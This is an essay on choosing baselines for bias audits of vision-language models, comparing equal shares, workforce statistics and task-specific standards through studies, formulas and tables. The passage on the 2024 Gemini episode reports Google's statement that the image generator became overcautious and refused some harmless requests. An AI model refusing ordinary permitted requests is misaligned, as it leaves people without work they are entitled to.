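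The models also disagree well beyond dermatology. Over all 33 roles, men made up 63% of the faces returned by OpenCLIP L/14 and 39% of those returned by H/14. Indian was the most common racial group for 28 roles in L/14 but for only 9 in H/14, where Latino was the most common for 12. For occupational therapists, the most common group was different in each of the four models.

Chat-style models also differ from one another. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues made four of them guess the gender of preschool teachers whose faces were hidden, the share of "male" answers ranged from 40% to 73% for the same 60 pictures.

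This argument is weaker where the models agree. All four returned between 1% and 10% men for "nurse", and between 88% and 95% men for "ambulance driver". These are the jobs where a model has most plausibly learned a real difference in the workforce. Disagreement between the models also does not favour equal shares over the workforce baseline, since an auditor using either would reject at least one of the dermatology results. But the disagreement does show that a skew is not necessarily accurate just because the model was trained on pictures of the real world.

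### Making a model choose a job

The healthcare audit covers only CLIP-type models. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tests five newer, chat-style models on a similar question, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The study used 420 FairFace photographs of adults, 30 for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. For every face, each model had to pick one of 32 labels, which were mostly ordinary jobs but also included "homemaker" and "criminal". The prompt told the model to choose "despite the limited context", so it could not answer that it didn't know.

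The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often for men. They chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for Indian women than for women of any other group, which is similar to the So-B-IT result for "homemaker".

Desai and colleagues also prompted the models to explain their choices. One version of Qwen chose "engineer" for a man and "homemaker" for a woman, and cited the person's smile both times. The two photographs differed in other ways too, but the stated reason cannot account for the different answers. Two other explanations, from different models, cited a turban, but one model labeled the wearer a criminal and the other chose "homemaker".

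Asking the models for reasons did not remove the overall skew. The number of "criminal" labels fell from 8 to 5 across all five models, but with 2,100 answers in each condition, that change is too small to show that reasoning helps.

Some of the photographs also weaken the premise that a cropped face contains no evidence about a job. One model labeled a man "police officer" when he wore a red hat that seemed to be part of a uniform, and another gave "musician", among other labels, for someone speaking into a microphone. Desai and colleagues accept both as reasonable uses of what the picture shows. If nurses' caps appear more often in pictures of women, for example, a model could return mostly women for "nurse" without using gender. The healthcare audit is especially vulnerable to this problem because it looks only at the 100 best matches in a large collection, and a few dozen such photographs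 could fill much of the list.

### The objection that no workforce looks like this

Critics of the equal-shares baseline point out that it doesn't match any actual workforce. No country's surgeons divide evenly among FairFace's seven racial groups, so a model that returned an even split would misrepresent the profession in every country.

The problem is clearest for age. Siddiqui and colleagues merged FairFace's nine age bands into three (0–19, 20–49, and 50 and over) and set the ideal at a third each. By that standard, an unbiased model would return about 33 people under 20 among its 100 surgeons. On average, 4.5% of the surgeons the four models returned were under 20, and 79.5% were aged 20 to 49. Siddiqui and colleagues count this as bias, and find age bias the strongest of their three kinds. But hardly anyone under 20 has finished training as a surgeon, so the models' results seem more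 sensible than the ideal.

Supporters can reply that the standard measures association and does not forecast anything. Hamidieh and colleagues define bias as a "disproportionate association" between a word and one group compared with others. On this reading, a score of 0 means the model links "surgeon" equally strongly with every group. It does not indicate how many surgeons each group has.

Evidence from the training data fits this reading. In LAION-400M captions that contained both the word "nurse" and a gendered pronoun, Hamidieh and colleagues found that 69% of the pronouns were female. For "CEO", 74% were male. Girrbach and colleagues found that such patterns predict most of the variation in CLIP's gender associations. A measure of association therefore captures something the model has learned, even if it is a poor guide to the workforce.

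I think the reply answers the objection that equal shares are factually wrong, but it doesn't explain why an association should count as a fault.

Siddiqui and colleagues call an equal split the "ideal case" and warn that departures from it could make hiring software unfair. That conclusion depends on the further premise that a person's face should not affect a judgement about their job.

The premise is easy to defend for gender and race in hiring. An employer can learn a good deal about an applicant's nursing skill from a licence or work record, but the applicant's face gives no evidence of it. The premise holds only partly for age, because looking ten years old is good evidence that someone is not a surgeon. An auditor could reasonably use equal shares for gender and race but not for age, based on a moral and practical judgement about which traits should be irrelevant to a job.

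## The case for workforce shares

A model that scores 0 against equal shares links a job equally strongly with every group. Supporters of the workforce baseline think a model that describes the world should instead reflect, for example, that most US nurses are women, just as it should reflect that most fire engines are red.

Supporters of workforce shares as a benchmark want models to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a model is calibrated about US nurses if women make up about 87% of the nurses in a large batch of images it retrieves or generates.

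Supporters of workforce shares mainly argue that the equal-shares standard cannot separate knowledge from prejudice. In the healthcare audit by Siddiqui and colleagues, women were on average 33.5% of the faces that four models returned for "dentist" and 39.25% of those for "laboratory technician". Measured against equal shares, the dentist results are more biased, scoring 0.014 compared with 0.006. But women are 38.6% of US dentists and 67.2% of clinical laboratory technologists and technicians, according to the 2025 averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The models were 5 points out for dentists and 28 points out for laboratory technicians, where they also had the wrong gender in the majority. An engineer who relied on the equal-shares scores would start by correcting the dentist results, where the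 error is smaller.

Even answers can also come at the cost of correct ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, studied questions with a single right answer, such as which group has the highest employment rate. They measured the diversity of a model's answers by entropy, on a scale from 0 (it always names the same group) to 1 (it names every group equally often). They proved that if a model chooses among *k* groups and is right a fraction *a* of the time, its diversity can be at most

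$$g_k(a)=-\frac{1-a}{\log k}\,\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}-\frac{a\log a}{\log k}$$

With two groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47, and one that is always right must score 0. A model can score 1 only by being right half the time, which is no better than chance.

The proof doesn't directly apply to a batch of nurses, because an accurate batch contains both women and men. On the same scale, a batch with the actual US mix would score 0.55, while the audit's mix of 95.75% women scores 0.25. For nurses, calibration would therefore make the models' output more diverse.

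### Three ways to show an occupation

Kay, Matuszek and Munson gave an early statement of the workforce standard in a study of image search, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They described three models that a search engine could follow. For a job that is 75% male, the stereotype model exaggerates the gender gap by showing more than 75% men, the reality model matches it by showing 75%, and the balanced model shows about 50%.

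Kay and his co-authors treated the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures as a "gold standard" for who holds each job and measured Google against them, though they did not say which model a search engine should choose. They matched 96 official occupations to search terms and downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each in July 2013. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each picture. The researchers kept 45 occupations after dropping those whose pictures were hard to interpret. Hairdressers, for example, usually appeared with a client.

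Google's results were fairly close to the workforce figures but differed in two ways. They underrepresented women, so in an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, only about 45% of the pictures would be expected to show women. They also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker (*p* = 0.06). The two effects combined to produce too many men in mostly male jobs, but they roughly cancelled out in mostly female jobs, where the share of women was about right. An equal-shares audit would have found large skews in both kinds of job, without revealing that the error was mainly in the mostly male ones.

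Users will not necessarily push a search engine towards accuracy. In another experiment, Kay and colleagues varied the mix of men and women in sets of eight pictures and asked participants to choose one picture for a business presentation and rate the whole set. Participants tended to choose people of the job's majority gender, and they gave higher ratings to sets dominated by that gender. A company that adjusts its results to please users could therefore drift towards the stereotype model, whereas labour statistics would give it a fixed target.

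However, a page of pictures with the correct share of women could still give a false impression of the women in the job, and an auditor who only counts faces would miss it. Many of the women in Google's pictures of construction workers were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not do the job. Across occupations, raters found people of the minority gender in a job less professional, competent and trustworthy, though the researchers acknowledge that some of this may reflect the raters' own prejudices.

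### Rescoring the healthcare audit

The bias score that Siddiqui and colleagues use works with any baseline, so an auditor can replace equal shares with workforce shares and leave the rest of the formula alone. For nurses, the models' average split is *p* = (0.0425, 0.9575), with men first. The workforce split is *b* = (0.127, 0.873), and the midpoint between them is *m* = (0.08475, 0.91525). The two divergences are

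$$D(p\,\|\,m)=0.0425\ln\frac{0.0425}{0.08475}+0.9575\ln\frac{0.9575}{0.91525}\approx 0.0139$$

$$D(b\,\|\,m)=0.127\ln\frac{0.127}{0.08475}+0.873\ln\frac{0.873}{0.91525}\approx 0.0101$$

Their average is 0.012. The score against equal shares was 0.150, so changing the baseline removes more than nine-tenths of the measured bias.

The remainder is still an error, because men appear at only a third of their actual share. The new score penalizes this fairly lightly, since even a model that returned no men would score only 0.046.

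The table gives the same calculation for eight roles. The workforce figures for paediatricians and orthopaedic surgeons come from the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), which covers doctors active in 2025. The figures for the other six roles come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Role | Women among the top 100 | Women in the US workforce | Score against equal shares | Score against workforce |
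|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 95.75% | 87.3% | 0.150 | 0.012 |
| Speech therapist | 79.5% | 97.3% | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 23.5% | 7.0% | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Surgeon | 32.25% | 25.9% | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Dentist | 33.5% | 38.6% | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Laboratory technician | 39.25% | 67.2% | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Paediatrician | 40.75% | 67.2% | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Pharmacist | 46.5% | 62.7% | below 0.001 | 0.013 |

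Using workforce shares as the baseline can raise the models' bias scores as well as lower them. Against equal shares, the result for paediatricians is one of the mildest in the audit, with women about 9 points short of half. But two-thirds of US paediatricians are women, so against the workforce share the models are 26 points short and the score is about eight times as high. The results for pharmacists are almost evenly split between women and men, but 63% of pharmacists are women, so the models underrepresent women there too.

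For surgeons, the direction of the error depends on the baseline. Women are 32% of the faces, which is less than an even split but more than their 26% share of US surgeons. The excess over the workforce share is uncertain, though, because it comes mostly from one model. OpenCLIP H/14 returned 49% women, while the other three models averaged about 27%. The official 26% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a household survey and the occupation has only 73,000 people.

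Orthopaedic surgeons are a clearer case. The models would have to return about twice as many women as they do now to reach equal shares, but fewer than a third as many to match the workforce.

Similar scores can hide a disagreement between the two baselines about the direction of the bias. Speech therapists score 0.049 against equal shares and 0.043 against the workforce, but the models return 30 points too many women by the first standard and 18 points too few by the second. The same reversal occurs for occupational therapists, as women are 77% of the faces and 92% of the US workforce. Pushing the results for either job towards an even split would make them reflect the workforce less accurately.

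Some roles are hard to rescore because no official job category clearly matches the prompt. The models returned 22% women for "hospital cleaner". The Bureau of Labor Statistics has one category for janitors and building cleaners, of whom 36% are women, and another for maids and housekeeping cleaners, of whom 86% are women. The error could be 14 or 64 percentage points, depending on which category is used. Race cannot be rescored this way, because a balanced face set has similar numbers of faces from groups that make up very different shares of the population.

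### Children and older doctors

The workforce baseline is easiest to defend for age. On average, 17.75% of the faces returned for "paediatrician" looked under 20, the highest share for any role in the audit, possibly because web pictures captioned with the word often show the patients. An auditor using workforce shares would count these faces as errors, but one using the equal-shares standard would count them in the models' favour.

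The workforce standard partly supports Siddiqui and colleagues' conclusion that the models show too few older health workers. Across the audit's 13 kinds of physician, about 19% of the faces looked 50 or over. But according to the AAMC, 24.3% of active US physicians are 65 or over, and more are between 50 and 64. The models seem to make doctors too young, although FairFace's uneven age groups may account for some of the shortfall.

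### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app found that its new image generator drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis when they had not asked for either, as Huang and colleagues recount. About three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Supporters of accuracy cite the episode as a warning against adding diversity to pictures regardless of the request.

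Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

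A generator calibrated to the relevant population would have avoided the historical errors without a special rule, because the share of Asian soldiers in the German army of the 1940s was close to zero. Raghavan still defended variety, arguing that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people, especially as Gemini has users all over the world. Google attributed the errors to a lack of exceptions and did not propose labour statistics as the remedy. The episode is good evidence against diversity as an unconditional rule, but much weaker evidence that pictures of nurses should match the US workforce.

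US federal policy has since made accuracy a condition of government purchases of AI models. In the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, President Trump told agencies not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The Office of Management and Budget implemented the order for large language models in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

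### Describing a rate and endorsing it

Critics of the workforce baseline reply that discrimination has partly shaped the workforce itself. If a model reproduces today's shares in millions of pictures, people may come to see those shares as natural. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written descriptions of workers with US labour statistics, but warned that even a perfect match "can naturalize inequities". The paper treats the official figures as a description of the workforce, not an ideal.

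Supporters can accept all of this, because describing a rate is different from endorsing it. The AAMC can report that 7% of orthopaedic surgeons are women without approving of that share. People who want to change the figure need to know it, and a model that drew women as half of all orthopaedic surgeons would make the shortage harder to see. Van der Linden and colleagues also note that output more balanced than reality can create a "surface fairness" that obscures deeper disparities.

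This reply deals with the charge that an accurate model approves of inequality. But pictures can influence people whether or not anyone means them as an endorsement. Kay and colleagues tested this by asking participants what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the participants search results with an altered gender mix and asked again. The new estimates fitted the equation

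$$\text{new estimate}=0.074+0.803\times\text{old estimate}+0.070\times\text{share of women shown}$$

Suppose someone believes that 20% of the people in a job are women. The equation predicts that their new estimate will be 24.9% after they see a page with 20% women, and 27.0% after they see one with 50% women. Seeing the balanced page instead of the accurate one therefore raises the estimate by about 2 points.

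That is a small effect, but it comes from a single page of search results. Kay and colleagues point to cultivation theory, which holds that repeated exposure to media gradually shapes people's beliefs about the world. If so, years of search results could have a much larger effect, though their experiment did not test this.

It did show that people start out fairly well informed, as the official figures explained about 72% of the variation in participants' first estimates. Accurate pictures would therefore mostly confirm what people already believe, and could correct some of their mistakes. Balanced pictures would pull estimates towards 50%, making them less accurate for most of the segregated jobs.

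Critics may think the benefits outweigh this drawback. Kay and colleagues cite research suggesting that beliefs about who does a job influence which careers people think they can pursue, so a boy who regularly saw male nurses might be more likely to consider nursing. No one in the experiment was choosing a career, so its results can't be used to estimate the size of this benefit. Supporters of the workforce baseline can accept that the benefit exists and still argue that a designer who shows equal numbers of male and female nurses for this reason is trying to change the profession, and should not present the result as a picture of the profession as it is. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Munson similarly hoped that search engine designers would at least know the consequences and make "conscious choices" about them.

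## The case for letting the task decide

To choose deliberately between showing nursing as it is and showing more male nurses, a designer has to know what people want the pictures for. On the third view, the same is true generally, and an uneven split is neither right nor wrong until someone has specified the question put to the model. "What percentage of US nurses are women?" and "Is the woman in this photograph a nurse?" both connect a job with a gender. The answer to the first is the workforce figure, 87.3%, but that figure doesn't settle the second.

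Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) develop a version of this view for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They argue that researchers too often treat any difference between groups as unfair. The US military draft, for instance, has applied to men but not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both gets the law wrong. They attribute failures like Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers to the same mistake of confusing legitimate differences with prejudice.

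### Descriptive, normative and correlation tests

Wang and colleagues divide fairness tests into three kinds. A descriptive test measures knowledge of the world as it is, and a normative test measures judgements about how it should be. A correlation test measures an association without specifying which of these the output should reflect. Applied to surgeons, the scheme looks like this:

| Kind of test | Example | What settles the right answer |
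|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Are most US surgeons men?" | Official figures |
| Normative | "Should hospitals try to recruit more women as surgeons?" | A stated value, together with the facts |
| Correlation | "Photo of a surgeon", run on a balanced face set | Nothing, until the auditor adds a baseline |

The healthcare audit by Siddiqui and colleagues is therefore a correlation test. Its prompts name no country and no purpose, so the auditor supplies the standard, whether that is equal shares or workforce shares. The same is true of two text benchmarks listed by Wang and colleagues, in which a model completes sentences such as "The woman worked as" that do not indicate which standard to use. In one, the researchers count any difference between the jobs given to women and men, while in the other they count only the amount by which the model exaggerates actual rates.

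Wang and colleagues think correlation tests are useful for finding associations that deserve a closer look, but too vague to establish whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. A learned association can be necessary, since a model that had never linked women with shopping could not recognise that stereotype. On this view, calling the link between women and nursing a fault requires an assumption about what the ranking is for.

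Few tests supply that premise. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and counted three of them twice because each had two different parts, which made 40 entries. A model could get a perfect score on 32 of these entries by ignoring groups altogether. Correlation tests made up 23 of the entries. Only three both specified their aim and required the model to treat groups differently, and none checked whether a model knows which groups are scarce in which jobs.

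The sorting involves some judgement. Wang and colleagues classed a test of gender bias in reference letters as normative because the letters had a clear use, but they accept that others might reasonably class it differently.

### One set of figures, two kinds of question

To fill the gap, Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative, with 2,000 questions each. Half of the questions in each benchmark require choosing one group over another, and half require treating the groups alike.

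Two of the eight draw on US labour statistics. In the descriptive one, the question is which of two groups has a disproportionately large share of an occupation, and the statistics contain the answer. In the normative one, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to bring a group into an occupation. The statistics only help to select the cases, which are well-paid jobs where a minority group's share is less than three-quarters of its share of the whole workforce. The answer also depends on a value that the researchers state openly, that affirmative action is needed to correct past discrimination, and someone could accept every figure and still reject that value. Because the statistics settle only the descriptive question, there is good reason to doubt that they can serve as a universal baseline.

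Wang and colleagues score the answers with two measures. Let *n* be the number of questions that call for choosing a group, *A* the number of these for which the model chooses the right one, and *W* the number of equal-treatment questions for which it wrongly chooses a group. Then

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{n},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

DiffAware (difference awareness) is low when a model fails to distinguish between groups where the difference matters. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) is low when it distinguishes between them where there is no difference. If a right group exists in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000, a model that chooses the right group in 600 of the first set and wrongly chooses a group in 300 of the second scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.67 on CtxtAware. A model that always chose a group, and chose the right one whenever it existed, would score 1 on DiffAware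 but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores a third on both.

They tested ten language models in late 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. No single instruction helped the models recognize when a difference was relevant. Instructions to be unbiased usually made DiffAware worse. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then switched to "neither" after such an instruction. Instructions to take group differences seriously improved DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

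A more recent study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggests that models do better if they first decide whether a situation calls for equal or different treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi K2.6, on the four normative benchmarks. Prompting the models to make this decision before answering gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with four other ways of prompting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. The evidence is only partly convincing, because a model can raise its DiffAware score just by choosing a group more often. Giving models the correct answer to the first step also did not always improve their final answers.

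Scoring the two kinds of question separately reveals failures that a combined score can hide. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reuses 1,819 of these questions, of which 698 require equal treatment and 1,121 require a difference. A model that always answered "neither" would get 38% right overall, with every answer right in the first group and wrong in the second.

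### Facts about groups and guesses about individuals

Huang and colleagues built a similar distinction into Fact-or-Fair. Supporters of the workforce baseline cite its accuracy limit. Huang and colleagues started from 19 US economic, social and health statistics, such as unemployment, voter turnout and life expectancy. None of these covers who holds a particular job, but the method would work for jobs too.

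For each statistic, Huang and colleagues wrote objective and subjective queries. In an objective query, the model must name the group with the highest or lowest rate, and its factuality score is the share of correct answers. A subjective query describes a situation, such as a teacher judging which of four people is most likely to qualify for university, and gives only each person's name, age, gender and race. Here they want the model to spread its choices evenly, because a difference between group averages does not show which of the four will succeed.

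Their fairness score combines two parts. The first, *E*, is the entropy measure of diversity, which is 1 when the model names every group equally often. The second, *K*, compares the answers about the highest rate with those about the lowest, and is 1 when the two sets of answers have the same mix. The combined score is

$$F=E+K-EK$$

A perfect result on either part therefore gives a perfect score, so a high score is not evidence of equal shares. An image generator that drew a man for every request would have no diversity, yet it would score 1 for gender because its output never changed. Midjourney showed a milder form of this, scoring 0.64 for diversity on the objective gender queries but 0.96 for fairness.

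The proved trade-off is between accuracy and diversity, not the combined score. With two options, a model that is right 75% of the time can score at most 0.81 for diversity. This limit applies to answers to the same question, so a model can still be accurate about groups and even-handed about individuals. GPT-4o came close to both. On objective gender queries it was right 95.6% of the time, with a diversity of 0.03. In the basic subjective scenarios it chose the group that matched the statistics only 54.4% of the time, with a diversity of 0.97. Developers therefore do not have to use one baseline for every task.

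The separation weakened when the prompt included the statistics. In 63.9% of those cases, GPT-4o chose the group that matched the statistics, even though the question was still about individuals.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The study covered six language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2, and four image generators: Midjourney, DALL-E 3, SDXL-Turbo and Flux 1.1 Pro. The language models correctly answered 84% to 97% of the objective gender queries but only 40% to 55% of the race queries, where guessing would give 25%. The image generators did little better than chance on either. This may reflect the test more than the generators, since a portrait of someone "representing" the highest unemployment rate is a strange way to report a statistic.

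### When "Cannot tell" is the right answer

Spreading guesses evenly is a poor ideal if the model can decline to guess. In FairLens, the face-photograph test that Khazaie and colleagues published in September 2026, the right answer depends on how much evidence the model has. The test has 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare. For 21, such as whether someone who works in aviation is more likely to be a pilot or a flight attendant, the researchers accept only "Cannot tell". The other 17 have a definite answer, usually because the question includes the evidence. For instance, the model should recommend a candidate who is described as having done an interview and met every criterion, whatever the face looks like.

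The share of sound answers ranged from 21.9% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 93.8% for Ovis2.5, a much smaller model than the leading commercial systems. The eight models averaged 82.2% on hiring questions, 60.0% on legal questions and 56.5% on healthcare questions. Hiring was probably easier because 15 of its 21 questions included the relevant evidence.

Caution alone is not enough for a high score. GPT-5.2 seldom assigned people a role without evidence, but 32.6% of its hiring answers were unsound. Only six of the 21 hiring questions call for "Cannot tell", so guessing on all six every time would have made only 28.6% of its answers unsound. It must also have given unsound answers to questions that included enough information. An auditor who rewarded only abstention would have missed those errors.

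Comparisons between groups are still necessary when models can abstain. InternVL3 gave sound answers 88.1% of the time, but on healthcare questions it gave unfavourable answers, such as "Sick", for 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people, a ninefold difference even though both rates are low.

The way FairLens scores some questions is open to a reasonable objection. One question asks whether a woman in healthcare is "more likely" to be a nurse or a doctor. Someone who knew the base rates would answer "nurse", because far more women work as nurses, but Khazaie and colleagues count that answer as unsound. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the question sounds descriptive, but the scoring contains a norm that a person's apparent group should not decide what role the model assigns them. That norm is easy to defend in a hospital or a job interview, where a wrong guess can harm someone and asking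 is easy, but it would be out of place in a guessing game that gives a point for every correct answer.

### A ranking formula with an open baseline

Rankings need a different approach, since a search has to return someone. Many audits of vision-language models use formulas from Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, who developed them for recruiters' searches on LinkedIn. The first is Skew@k. If group *i* has a share *pᵢ* of the top *k* results and the desired share is *bᵢ*, then

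$$\mathrm{Skew}_i@k=\ln\frac{p_i}{b_i}$$

A group's skew is 0 when it has its desired share, positive when it has more and negative when it has less. Suppose 32,000 men and 48,000 women meet the requirements of a search, so the desired shares are 40% and 60%. If the top 100 has 20 men and 80 women, the skew is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for women. MaxSkew is the highest skew of any group, and MinSkew is the lowest.

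The result depends on where the list stops, so Geyik and co-authors added a measure that covers the whole ranking. NDKL, short for normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, compares the mix of everyone ranked so far with the desired mix at each position:

$$\mathrm{NDKL}=\frac1Z\sum_{i}\frac{D(p^{(i)}\,\|\,b)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *p*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the mix among the first *i* results, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Z* is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(*i* + 1). The weights for the first three positions are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, so an imbalance near the top counts for more. Unlike Skew, NDKL does not show which group has the advantage.

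Both formulas need the desired distribution *b* as an input, and neither provides it. The effect is easy to see with the average results of the healthcare audit:

| Desired share of women | MaxSkew for "nurse" | MaxSkew for "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal shares) | 0.65, favouring women | 0.30, favouring men |
| 47% (FairFace training photographs) | 0.71, favouring women | 0.25, favouring men |
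| US workforce (87.3% of nurses, 25.9% of surgeons) | 0.09, favouring women | 0.22, favouring women |

LinkedIn instead set the desired distribution for each search to the gender mix of the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. For any number of top results, each gender then had to fill at least its share of the places, rounded down. If 60% of the qualified candidates were women, the top 5 had to include three women and two men.

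In a three-week experiment in 2018, LinkedIn gave half of its recruiting customers the adjusted rankings. With these rankings, 95% of searches met the requirement, compared with 33% with the ordinary rankings. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted showed no statistically significant change. For this task, at least, the company could enforce its baseline with little apparent harm to recruiting.

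However, the qualified pool itself depends on who was hired in the past. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) point out that employers treat experience as a sign of suitability, so existing segregation between jobs affects who gets hired next. A recruiter who asks for ten years' experience as a surgeon will get a pool that reflects who was able to become a surgeon ten years ago, and LinkedIn's rule preserves that mix.

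Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, applied Skew and NDKL to vision-language models. Their prompts contained words such as "smart", "honest" and "criminal", which they assumed should be unrelated to a person's group, but they expected a search for a "19th century dockworker" to return mostly men. They did not test job titles, so an auditor who uses their method for "surgeon" has to decide which of these cases the word is more like. Berg and colleagues call the definition of bias a "normative, subjective and contextual question".

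Later work has mostly chosen the desired distribution by convention. *They're All Doctors* (2024) states that it should be uniform in a fair setting, and *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) also measures divergence from a uniform split. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the make-up of the face collection, and *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) does the same for a set of captioned photographs. The two conventions nearly coincide for gender in FairFace but would differ widely in a collection that was 70% men. LinkedIn recalculated the desired distribution for every search. Researchers using FairFace cannot calculate it LinkedIn's way, because the dataset does not record who is qualified for what, so they keep it fixed.

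### Can developers pick a flattering baseline?

Critics can object that this flexibility invites abuse. A developer who could choose a baseline for each job would compare nurses with the workforce and pharmacists with equal shares, and would have a respectable justification for each choice. On the scale that Siddiqui and colleagues use, this would lower the models' scores from 0.150 to 0.012 for nurses and from 0.013 to below 0.001 for pharmacists, making both results look good.

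The danger comes from choosing the baseline after seeing the results. Developers can avoid it by stating the task and the rule for the baseline before the test, then applying that rule to every job. LinkedIn did something close to this. Its targets varied from search to search, but one published rule determined them all, so nobody could adjust a target after an embarrassing result. Outsiders could still dispute the rule, just as they can dispute the list of racial groups used in an equal-shares score.

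Letting the task decide works less well for a general-purpose model such as CLIP, which has no single task, so its developer could name whichever use makes the model look best. An auditor can publish the actual shares, score them against more than one baseline, and leave it to people testing a particular product to judge whether it is biased.

Once someone has named the task, the choice of baseline is often fairly narrow:

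| Task | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Report a statistic | "What share of US nurses are women?" | The actual rate in the stated population |
| Illustrate a job | A page of pictures of nurses | Workforce shares to show the profession as it is, or a deliberately chosen mix to broaden its appeal |
| Rank applicants | The best candidates for a nursing post | The mix among qualified applicants |
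| Label a stranger | "Nurse or doctor?", with only a face to go on | No shares at all: the model should answer "Cannot tell" |

Illustrating a job is the hardest case, because the same request can serve either purpose. Someone who types "nurse" into an image search may be writing a report on the profession or designing a leaflet to recruit men, and a single picture cannot reflect a workforce that is 87.3% female. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user make such choices, as Google Translate did when it offered both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the gender-neutral Turkish sentence "o bir doktor". An image service could ask what the picture is for, or offer several and let the user choose.

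## What a test on balanced faces measures

An auditor who has chosen a baseline still has to compare it with the right quantity. The workforce figure for nurses answers the question "What share of nurses are women?" A test on a balanced face set asks something closer to "Which of these women and men are most likely to be nurses?" A model could have perfectly accurate beliefs about nursing and still answer the second question with a list that matches neither the workforce nor an even split. (A model's beliefs, in this sense, are just the probabilities that its output implies.)

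### From the share of nurses to the chance of being one

Suppose women are 88% of nurses, nurses are 2% of all workers, and the workforce has as many women as men. The probability that a nurse is a woman, written P(woman | nurse), is then 88%. The probability that a working woman is a nurse, P(nurse | woman), follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{woman})=\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{nurse})\,P(\text{nurse})}{P(\text{woman})}=\frac{0.88\times0.02}{0.5}=0.0352$$

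The probability that a woman is a nurse is about 3.5%. For a man, it is 0.12 × 0.02 / 0.5, or about 0.5%. A woman is therefore 7.3 times as likely as a man to be a nurse, but most women and most men are not nurses.

Now give an accurate model 10,000 face photographs, half of them of women, and suppose the faces reveal nothing relevant except gender. The model has only those two probabilities to go on, and its output depends on what the auditor makes it do with them:

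- If it draws faces at random in proportion to each person's chance of being a nurse, the women have a total weight of 5,000 × 0.0352 = 176 and the men 5,000 × 0.0048 = 24. Women make up 88% of the draw on average.
- If it ranks the faces and keeps the top 100, all 100 are women, because every woman's chance is higher than every man's.
- If it has to say whether each person is a nurse, its best answer is "not a nurse" all 10,000 times.

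| What the model does with the same belief | Women among the faces it picks | Bias score against equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Draws faces in proportion to the chance of being a nurse | 88% | 0.089 |
| Ranks the faces and keeps the top 100 | 100% | 0.216 |
| Judges each face separately | It picks no one | None |

The scores use the formula from the healthcare audit by Siddiqui and colleagues, which has a maximum gender score of 0.216. So a model that ranked faces according to accurate workforce figures would get the worst possible score.

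A model with badly wrong estimates would get the same result. If it estimated that women were 55% of nurses, or 99%, it would still rank every woman above every man. When gender is the only clue, a ranking shows which group the model links more strongly with the job, but not by how much, so it cannot separate an accurate estimate from a stereotype.

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) count it as gender bias if CLIP matches "CEO" more closely with men than with women. They acknowledge that they judge bias against a "statistically neutral standard" and that large US firms have more male than female CEOs.

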